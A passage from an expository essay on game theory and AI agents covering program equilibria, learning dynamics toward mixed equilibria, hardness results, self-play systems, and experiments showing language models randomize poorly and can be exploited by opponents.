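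The method works because copying passes the same action up the chain. If the two robots at the door each did the opposite of what they simulated, the action would flip at every level. Whether a robot went through would then depend on whether its chain had an odd or even number of programs, and each robot would go through about half the time. In matching pennies, the matcher copies and the mismatcher reverses, which is why the simulating programs in that game finished without predicting anything.

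### Several players and private draws

Simulating a randomizing opponent gives only a sample of what it might do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and Bob either returns $4 or keeps everything.

Suppose Alice's program simulates Bob's program once and sends the money only if the simulated Bob is fair. If Bob's program is greedy with probability q, Alice sends the money with probability 1 − q. Bob gets 2 + 4q dollars on average when she sends it, so his overall average is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is highest at q = 1/4, where he earns $2.25 instead of the $2 he gets by always being fair. But if Alice simulates him twice and sends the money only if he is fair both times, his average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0, so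 he has no reason to randomize.

With three players, simulation is harder to stop. If each program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates both of the others, new simulations start faster than old ones end. A formula in the paper gives the whole process only about a 1% chance of finishing.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count limits how deep its simulations can go. Before simulating the others, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence, so their counts are lower than its own and the process must end. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which each responds to the others' moves in earlier rounds. With this shared randomness, they can reach almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-match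 programs can.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain cooperation in the following game. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If pirate 1 defects by trying to take more, he gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he defects with probability 3/4, using private draws. The others simulate him separately, so each sees him defect and hires a lawyer with probability 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66. Either way he gets more than the 10 he would get by cooperating, so the agreement breaks down.

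This reverses the role of randomness in matching pennies. Private draws make cheating profitable for the pirates, and the punishers need to see the same draws. The programs that use shared randomness can even treat any use of private randomness as an offence. That seems too strict as a general rule. Oesterheld and Filan discussed an agent that has to choose a password, which would be useless if everyone could predict it.

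### Language models that read programs

Language models can write and read programs, so researchers can now test some of these ideas. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models read programs. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

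The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88.0% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategy names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right for 84.2%. The models were therefore mostly following the logic of the code rather than recognizing famous strategies by name. They were significantly less accurate on programs that randomize.

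These scores show that models can often predict a program's behaviour from its code, and newer models would probably do better. But the test is much easier than mutual prediction, because the imagined opponent always cooperates and never reads any code.

In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 played ten-stage matches against each other. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Before writing the next program, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a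 player loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, but the agents kept adapting. Another language model classified only 9.9% of the programs written from the second stage on as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards short programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to past moves and don't need the opponent's code. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move before choosing its own, but the program assumed the opponent followed a simple greedy strategy.

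Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if more successful kinds became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable.

The results suggest that agents with access to code may still prefer to learn from behaviour when a game repeats. They are weak evidence for program equilibrium, which was meant for games played only once. Neither game is purely competitive, so the experiments also don't test whether open code helps where definite predictions are self-defeating.

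Real agents may also reveal only part of their code. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a player who knows the prompt of an opponent's language model but not its weights, or who has the weights but can't do much with them.

### Which games allow definite predictions

Tennenholtz's theorem gives a test for whether open code can replace randomness in a game. Some combination of definite actions must give every player at least their threat point.

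| Game | Payoffs from definite actions | Threat points | Can certain predictions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 and 3 if both cooperate | 1 and 1 | yes |
| Two drivers | 1 and 1 if they pass | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |
| Two robots at a door | 1 and 1 if one goes | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 and 0 in a tie | 0 and 0 | yes, barely |
| Matching pennies | always 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | no |
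| Moriarty and Holmes | 100 and −100, 0 and 0, or −50 and 50 | 40 and −40 | no |

In rock-paper-scissors, programs that read each other's code can be in equilibrium while their moves are predictable with certainty, because the game allows ties. Each program could play rock if the other is an exact copy of it, and otherwise choose each move with probability one third. Both then play rock, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, since every program averages 0 against random play. This equilibrium is stable only because each program would randomize if the other were different. It is also weak, because a player who switched programs would lose nothing.

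In matching pennies, every certain outcome gives −1 to one player, who could average 0 by submitting a program that tosses a coin. Programs that can read each other are therefore in equilibrium only if both toss fair coins, and Holmes and Moriarty must also keep their earlier odds. Players in such games gain nothing from revealing their code and may lose a great deal if it contains a pattern. Oesterheld made this point to Filan about algorithmic trading firms, which usually keep their programs secret because one firm's profit is largely another's loss.

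## Whether agents reach consistent predictions and stay there

Agents in a mixed equilibrium have little reason to stay there. If the mismatcher plays 50/50, a matcher who drifts to 60% heads loses nothing, so it has no incentive to return. It gains one only if the mismatcher reacts, and by reacting the mismatcher leaves the equilibrium too.

If the two drivers both keep left, each has a reason to continue, because keeping right 10% of the time would lose her 0.1 on average. This equilibrium is strict, meaning each player has only one best response. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player who mixes has at least two best responses.

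*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies a large family of learning rules in which players shift towards actions that have done well so far, with a penalty that keeps the shifts gradual. It proves that under these rules, an equilibrium that isn't strict can't be both stable and attracting. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for players who learn from partial information, and shows that strict equilibria attract these players.

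### Learners that circle the equilibrium

In matching pennies, let x be the matcher's lean towards heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let y be the mismatcher's. The matcher's expected payoff is xy, and the mismatcher's is −xy. At the equilibrium, x and y are both 0.

Suppose that after each round, both players adjust their strategies slightly in the direction that would have raised their own payoff. If η is the size of the step, the new values are

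x′ = x + ηy

y′ = y − ηx

When we square these and add them, the terms in xy cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the square root of 1 + η², as de Montbrun and Renault (2022) point out in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. If the matcher starts at 60% heads and the mismatcher at 50%, the circle is wide enough after about 320 steps for a player to reach 0% or 100% heads.

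Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. Each loop around the equilibrium is about 37% wider than the last at η = 0.1, and about 3% wider at η = 0.01.

The players do better if they take turns. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that their distance from equilibrium then neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, but that their average strategies approach the equilibrium. The reason is simple. Each step subtracts ηx from y, so the sum of all the values of x so far is the total change in y divided by −η. If y starts at 0 and stays between about −0.2 and 0.2, then at η = 0.1 that sum never exceeds about 2 in size. After 1,000 steps, the average of x is at most about 0.002. The matcher's average chance of heads is then within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, while its current chance still swings between about 40% and 60%. (When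 both players move at once, this argument fails because the circle keeps growing, and in the version of the game without limits on x and y even the averages diverge.)

An average of 50% is a poor prediction of such a player's next move, since it can be off by 10 percentage points, and an opponent who notices the cycle can exploit it. But if the player privately picks one of its past strategies at random and plays it, 50% is the right prediction for anyone who can't see which one it picked.

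### Anticipation and damping

A small change to the learning rule makes the players' current strategies converge as well. In optimistic gradient play, each player responds to a forecast of the other's strategy. The matcher replaces y with y plus the last change in y, which assumes that the change will repeat. The mismatcher does the same with x.

De Montbrun and Renault prove that the optimistic rule converges in matching pennies whenever η is below 1/√3, or about 0.58. Their formula for the convergence rate lets us compare the two rules over 100 steps. The figures for the optimistic rule leave out a constant factor that depends on where the players start.

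| Step size η | Distance after 100 steps, plain rule | Distance after 100 steps, optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 times the start | 0.995 times the start |
| 0.1 | 1.64 times the start | 0.60 times the start |
| 0.3 | 74 times the start | 0.005 times the start |

So the outward spiral turns inward if both players make even a crude forecast of each other. Convergence is guaranteed when one player's gain is the other's loss, but the optimistic rule may not converge in other games of this form.

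Regularization also works. Suppose each player pays a penalty for leaning away from 50/50, equal to α/2 times the square of its lean. The matcher's step becomes η(y − αx), the mismatcher's becomes −η(x + αy), and each step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ηα)² + η².

This is below 1 if η is less than 2α/(1 + α²). With α = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 22% of its starting value over 100 steps. With α = 0.02, the same step size is too large and the players spiral outward again, so a weaker penalty needs smaller steps.

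The penalty is harmless in matching pennies because the equilibrium is already 50/50, but it would draw Holmes and Moriarty away from their equilibrium odds, much as softmax choice did. A designer who wants the exact equilibrium therefore has to weaken the penalty and shrink the steps as training goes on.

### What the impossibility theorems exclude

These remedies don't extend to all games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule is certain to reach equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

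One of their examples is a three-player version of matching pennies, due to Jordan. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium all three play 50/50. As in the Holmes game, each player's odds are the ones that make someone else indifferent, so the right odds for player 1 depend only on player 3's payoffs. If player 3 gets 1.04 instead of 1 for one of its two ways of differing, player 1 should choose one of its actions about 51% of the time. The proof goes roughly as follows:

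1. Suppose player 1 is at 51% and the others are at 50%. In the game with the altered payoff, this is the equilibrium, so a rule that converges there must leave player 1 where it is.
2. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs. It must therefore also stay at 51% in the original game, where the right figure is 50%.
3. The same holds for the other two players, so nobody corrects their own drift. Only the players' reactions to one another could bring them back, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that in at least one direction these reactions push the players further away.

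The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules that use only the current strategies. It does not cover two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Players in these games can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own, and some uncoupled rules converge. Randomness also helps players get close to equilibrium. In Foster and Young's model, players who test hypotheses are near equilibrium most of the time. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied a random uncoupled rule that almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria.

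Hart and Mas-Colell also compare their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's choices must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, so the knowledge players need to be in equilibrium is not enough for them to reach it.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, let the update rule use everyone's payoffs. They require only that it be deterministic and continuous and that, within a given game, it depend on nothing but the current strategies. Their counterexample is a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. No such rule can make the loop as a whole attract every starting point, because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies does not.

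A loop of equilibria is a coincidence of the payoffs, and almost all games have only isolated equilibria. For those games, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works by picking one equilibrium and moving all players straight towards it. But they also prove a version of their impossibility result for approximate equilibria, which doesn't depend on coincidence because it holds for a range of games near the original one. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it covers tolerances up to about 0.09.

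Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem also depends on a demanding definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the loop alike. A rule that moves straight towards one equilibrium reaches it from any starting point, even in the counterexample, but the players can't take a step until someone has found that equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always reaches equilibrium has a similar problem, in that even one step is too hard to compute. They prove this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions, but the general conjecture is open.

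### How hard equilibria are to find

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why computer scientists can't use their usual method, proving a problem NP-complete, to show that finding a game's equilibrium is hard. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

Finding an equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. In a typical one, we know one end of a line in an enormous network of separate lines and loops, and we have to find another end. One must exist, but following the line to it may take an exponential number of steps. In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a four-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. *Settling the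 Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extends this result to two-player games. Nobody knows a fast method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to find. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, fast algorithms can find strategies for two players from which neither could gain more than about 0.31 by switching. For three players, the figure is 0.5. A tolerance of 1 for this gain would be meaningless, because any strategies would meet it. Deng and colleagues prove that for any fixed tolerance below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players for which no fast algorithm can find such strategies, if PPAD problems take as long as researchers suspect.

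This limits learning as well as calculation, because if agents could learn their way to equilibrium quickly in every game, we could simulate them to find equilibria quickly. It seems to me the most robust of the negative results, since it holds whether or not the agents have memories, randomize or know each other's payoffs. But it concerns the worst cases, so a particular game may still be easy. For example, linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in a time that grows moderately with the size of the payoff table.

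### What self-play achieves

In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against itself. The method has produced its best results in zero-sum games, including games with hidden information, where a predictable player reveals what it is hiding. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program Libratus outplayed champions at two-player poker in 2017, using unusually large bets that weren't then part of top-level play.

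Stratego involves far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways, whereas a player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego system that cost a few thousand dollars to train. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the system would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

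Sokota and colleagues credit a schedule much like the one the penalty calculation implies. Ataraxos begins with strong regularization and large updates, then reduces both together, which suppresses the cycles. When the researchers weakened the regularization too quickly, the system improved fast at first, but its play became less random and often easy to exploit.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used a simpler method for a real-time strategy game in which players can see only part of the map. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The network consistently played better with a moving average of its parameters than with the latest ones. This resembles the averaging that helped in matching pennies, although averaging a network's parameters isn't the same as averaging its strategies.

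These results show that the cycling problem is manageable in practice, even in enormous games. They don't show that the systems are close to equilibrium, since a strategy can beat every champion and still have a counter that no human has found. The conditions were also favourable. The games are zero-sum, which is where the theorems allow convergence, and one developer controls both players, so both use the same learning rule and schedule. (Ataraxos also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but there too one developer trained all the players together.) When rival companies train agents separately and the agents first meet after training, the agents have neither advantage.

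### Settling on different predictions, or bad ones

The plain gradient rule that spirals outward in matching pennies works well for the two drivers. Let x and y now be the drivers' leans towards keeping left. Both drivers gain when the leans agree, so the rule becomes x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y + ηx. Each step multiplies the sum of the leans by 1 + η and their difference by 1 − η. The drivers therefore become more alike and more decided until both always take the same side. If one starts by keeping left 60% of the time and the other 45%, the sum is positive, so both end up always keeping left.

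So a small accident at the start decides which convention they learn. This doesn't matter while they only meet each other. But a driver who learned in Britain and one who learned in France will block each other, like the drivers with different oracles, even though each one's predictions are consistent and came true every day at home. Two AI agents from separate training runs could conflict in the same way, and neither could detect the problem from its own record.

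Learners can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both go after it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. It is a strict equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. But hunting the stag has the higher expected value only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to join in, so two learners who start at 50% both move towards hunting hares and stay there.

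### A shared signal

A signal that several agents receive can solve some of these problems by leading the agents to a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two delivery robots reach a crossing at the same time, and each can yield or push on. The table gives a robot's payoff.

| | The other yields | The other pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **It yields** | 6 | 2 |
| **It pushes on** | 7 | 0 |

Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats the robots alike is for each to yield with probability 2/3, which gives each an average payoff of about 4.67. Suppose a traffic controller chooses with equal probability among three plans: both yield, only the first robot pushes on, or only the second does. The controller tells each robot just its own part.

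A robot told to push on knows that the other will yield, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A robot told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to push on or yield, so it earns 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both robots therefore obey, and each averages 5.

Although the plan is random, neither robot is ever indifferent between its actions, so each has a reason to stay in this equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium doesn't provide this stability in matching pennies, because the players remain as indifferent as they are without a signal.

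Correlated equilibria are also easier to reach. Calibrated forecasters approach them on average, and so do some uncoupled rules, which can't reliably reach Nash equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly call this a "Coordination Conservation Law", meaning that there must be some coordination in either the learning process or the equilibrium concept.

Correlated equilibria are also usually easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The average of two correlated equilibria is another one, since the controller can toss a coin to decide which to use, and linear programming finds one quickly if the whole payoff table fits in memory. But *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one can be PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium, when players have so many strategies that the set can only be described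 compactly.

Their proof uses a looser version of a fixed point, called a fixed set. This is a finite set of inputs, each of which is an average of the function's outputs on that set. The forecaster who alternated between 60% and 40% never found the fixed point at 50%, but the two forecasts form a fixed set because each produces the other. We can easily find a rough fixed set by applying the function repeatedly and collecting the results. Finding a fixed set becomes hard when we demand more precision than the permitted number of points easily allows.

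### Oracles that choose the outcome

Like the controller, a shared reflective oracle selects one equilibrium for all its users, but that equilibrium may be a bad one, such as the drivers' 50/50 odds. Alignment researchers have therefore looked for oracles, or ways of using them, that lead to better outcomes.

In one proposal, an agent asks the oracle for the odds of its own actions and the other agent's. If some small joint change would benefit both, the agent makes its part of that change with a small probability. The oracle's answers must still be true after the agents act on them, which is possible only if no such improvement is left. Two of these agents can't remain at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain if they both cooperated a little more.

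An agent that follows the rule without limits keeps offering its half of the improvement to an unconditional defector and ends up cooperating with it. The agent therefore needs a minimum payoff, below which it defects. If two agents each demand too large a share, they both defect.

The rule can also get stuck when both hunters go for hares. If both slightly raise their chance of hunting the stag, both do worse, because they would seldom choose it together. Raising it further helps only once each hunts the stag more than 3/8 of the time. A shared random signal removes this obstacle. The hunters can agree to hunt the stag on the same 1% of signals, and each then gets 4 instead of 3 on those occasions.

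A more ambitious aim is an oracle that always selects an outcome that no other could improve on for everybody. Here the mathematics runs into a lack of convexity. Suppose program A tosses a fair coin, and program B asks the oracle twice whether A returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the first answer is 0, B plays move 3. If both answers are 1, it plays move 1, and if the answers are 1 and then 0, it plays move 2. The question is exactly at the threshold, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability r, and B's moves have probabilities

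r², r(1 − r) and 1 − r.

At r = 0, B always plays move 3, and at r = 1 it always plays move 1. An even mixture of these two strategies never uses move 2. But any r strictly between 0 and 1 gives move 2 a positive probability, so no oracle produces the mixture. B's possible strategies form a curve that doesn't contain the straight line between its ends, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to them. The proof that reflective oracles exist avoids this problem by working with the table of the oracle's answers, but choosing the best outcome requires comparing the strategies themselves.

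One fix is to require each agent's strategy to change continuously with its predictions, as in softmax choice. The agents then no longer respond exactly optimally to those predictions.

Another solution is to use a correlated oracle, which randomly draws one complete set of answers in advance and gives every agent that asks a given question the same answer, however often it asks. Each answer must be the best one for the agent to act on, given what it reveals about the rest of the draw. B's two questions then always get the same answer, so B plays move 1 with probability r and move 3 otherwise, and every mixture of the two is available. The set of such oracles is convex and has a closed graph as the game's payoffs change, and agents that use one play a correlated equilibrium. But because all the players' random choices come from a single draw, this works in matching pennies only if neither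 player can look up the answer the other received.

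## How much a predictable agent loses

A player of matching pennies loses every round if its opponent can look up its move. If the player randomizes and the opponent knows only the probability of each move, the player loses less on average. Exploitability measures this loss as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns on average against the opponent best suited to beat it.

### From odds to losses

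Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p. It averages 2p − 1 per round against a mismatcher who always plays heads, and 1 − 2p against one who always plays tails. The most damaging opponent picks the face that leaves the matcher with less, so the matcher averages −|2p − 1|. The value of matching pennies is 0, so the matcher's exploitability is |2p − 1| per round. This loss is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.6, and 1 if the matcher always plays the same face.

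A fair coin isn't the safest choice in every game. Moriarty can guarantee himself the value of his game with Holmes, an average of 40 points, only by getting off at Dover with his equilibrium probability of 60%. If he tosses a fair coin instead, Holmes can go to Dover every time and hold him to an average of 25 points, 15 less than that value.

These figures are worst cases, because a real opponent may have to learn the player's odds by watching. In n fair tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√n. A mismatcher who waits for a difference twice that large needs about 100 rounds to notice that a player favours heads 60% of the time, and about 10,000 rounds to notice 51%. An opponent that has the player's code, or has already played many copies of the player, doesn't need to wait.

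How exploitable an agent is depends on its actions, not its beliefs. A matcher with a correct 50/50 belief still loses every round if it breaks ties between its actions by a fixed rule that its opponent knows.

Joshua Foster (not the Foster who worked with Young, Vohra and Hart) found a rule of this kind in current language models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026). The models played a variant of matching pennies. In one version, the matcher's two actions are equally good against a 50/50 opponent. When the models reasoned before answering as the matcher, Google's Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 trials. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. An opponent who knew the order of the options could have won the larger prize almost every time.

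### The right frequency in the wrong order

A matcher who alternates between heads and tails plays each face half the time, but a mismatcher who notices the pattern wins every round. The matcher's loss depends on how well the opponent can predict the next move from everything it has seen. If the opponent can correctly give heads a probability of pₜ in round t, the matcher stands to lose |2pₜ − 1| on average in that round. A matcher who switches faces with probability 0.6 after each round still plays heads half the time overall, but loses 0.2 per round on average, the same as one who plays heads with probability 0.6 every round.

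Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies. The prompt stated that the equilibrium was a 50/50 mixture. When asked for a move without any reasoning, the three larger models came very close to those frequencies, but by alternating between the two moves. In some runs without random sampling, both players chose each move exactly half the time, yet one player won every round. The loser never adapted, even though it could see the payoffs.

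Newer models have the same habit. Foster asked six models to choose between two actions with equal odds, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices each time. Five of them switched actions from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas fair coin flips would split evenly in about 12.

Language models also avoid repeats. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Truly random lists most often contain three repeats, but the lists from models trained to follow instructions most often contained none.

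People can be predictable too, though experts are less so. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. Servers won about equally often in each direction, as equilibrium requires, but even the best players changed direction too often for their serves to be random. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that penalty takers and goalkeepers in professional football did equally well with each of their options, and that their earlier choices didn't help to predict the next one.

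### Random for one opponent and not for another

Whether a player is unpredictable depends on what its opponent knows and can compute. Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that uses a fixed rule to turn a short number, the seed, into a long sequence. Anyone who has the seed and the rule can reproduce the whole sequence.

Suppose a player keeps a 128-bit seed secret and uses the sequence to choose between heads and tails. An opponent with unlimited computing power could run the generator on every possible seed and discard those that don't fit the moves so far. Each round rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after about 128 rounds very few are left, and the opponent can soon predict every later move. A real opponent can't do this, because trying every seed would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion seeds per second.

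Cryptographic generators are designed so that no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, although many have survived long attempts to break them. Ordinary generators aren't designed to meet it. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, has an internal state of 19,937 bits, and linear equations connect each bit of its output to that state. An opponent who has seen about 20,000 of its coin tosses can usually solve the equations and predict the rest, even though the tosses would look fair in most statistical tests.

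In Foster's experiments, some models could request random numbers from a tool that calculated each number from a master seed and a label for the trial. The models never saw the seeds, so the numbers were effectively random to them. But the paper lists the master seeds, so a reader who also has the experiment's files can reproduce every number.

### Working out the odds and picking one action

Foster's main experiment used a game in which one prize is much larger than the others. Row wants their choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. The most lopsided version, with a base prize of $10, has the following prizes (Row's first):

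| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row plays bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Column plays left only one time in eight, just rarely enough that the $80 prize doesn't make either choice better for Row. Row still plays top half the time, because its odds depend on Column's prizes, which are the same as in the even version of the game. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and didn't mention equilibrium or randomizing. Each trial was a new conversation, and nobody was paid.

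All six models played top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they reasoned first. People did so 96% of the time in the Goeree and Holt (2001) experiment from which Foster took the game. A Column player who expects this plays right and earns nearly $20, compared with $15 in equilibrium. Row then gets little more than $10, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

The models often calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. Foster read a random sample of replies and found this in all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose top.

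Copies of a model tend to make the same choice. This can make a definite choice risky even in a game played once, although such a choice is no mistake on the view that only beliefs need to be uncertain. In Row's role in the lopsided game, two replies from the same model to the same prompt agreed at least 90% of the time, whereas two equilibrium choices would agree half the time. An opponent that has met one copy can therefore predict the next one's choice fairly well. It may also be able to tell which model it is facing, since *FLIPS* (2026) identifies models by the flaws in the random sequences they produce.

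West and Potts measured how much an agent loses through such predictability in repeated play. Their models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each possible next move and played the counter to the most likely one. In a second game, the model hid in one of several places and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the larger models.

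| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 before instruction training | −15 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 after Meta's instruction training | −50 | −38 |

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to be partly why language models sample poorly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that in every model family they could compare, the instruction-trained version sampled worse than the original, and each further stage of training widened the gap. In a single reply, the same models could still accurately describe the distribution they failed to sample from.

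Explicit reasoning doesn't fix this by itself. Foster also tested the models without an opponent, giving them only an instruction such as "choose J with probability 2/3". Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier action every time. Qwen3.8 missed the prescribed odds by 9 percentage points on average when it answered immediately and by 18 when it reasoned, because reasoning is aimed at finding the best answer and the likelier action appears to be the best.

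*Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models were less likely to consider the equilibrium when the prompt didn't call the game matching pennies. They instead tried to guess what the other player was thinking, and their choices became erratic.

### Getting randomness from outside

All six of Foster's models followed prescribed odds about as closely as chance allows when they had the random-number tool. In the game, they also had to decide whether to use the tool and what odds to apply. To measure how much an opponent could still gain by predicting a model, Foster chose the opponent's best action from half of the model's replies to each prompt and tested it on the other half. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

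| Model | Used the tool when prizes were lopsided | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 24% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24% | 11% |

For Haiku and Luna, the gain with the tool was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 used the tool almost always when the prizes were even, but not when the large prize biased it toward one side, which is when an opponent could gain most. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time and still did worst, because it applied the wrong odds. As Column in the most lopsided version, it played left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

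The tool therefore solves the problem of acting at random, but not of choosing the odds. Foster recommends that users who know the right odds state them in the prompt and supply the tool. These models are small or inexpensive, and their makers' strongest models might choose better odds.

A model can also randomize without a tool by using text it generates as the source of chance. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. For example, the characters k7Qz have the standard codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which could stand for scissors. With a long enough string, the possible remainders can be almost equally likely even if the model favours certain characters.

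Misaki and Akiba tested this in rock-paper-scissors, with 100 games against each of ten programs built to exploit patterns. The programs saw all previous moves by both players, while the model saw none. The model lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely. Telling it to choose randomly reduced the losses, and using the random string brought its average score close to zero. Reasoning helps here because the model uses it to do arithmetic on a string that is already random. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong.

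The string is private only if the opponent can't reproduce it. An opponent with the model's weights, its prompt and the random numbers its software uses to pick each word could generate the same string. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, in which a strong model works through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in its reasoning. This also works fairly well, but the model needs a seed, has to track the generator's state between moves, and uses a lot of computation for each number.

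### How well models predict others

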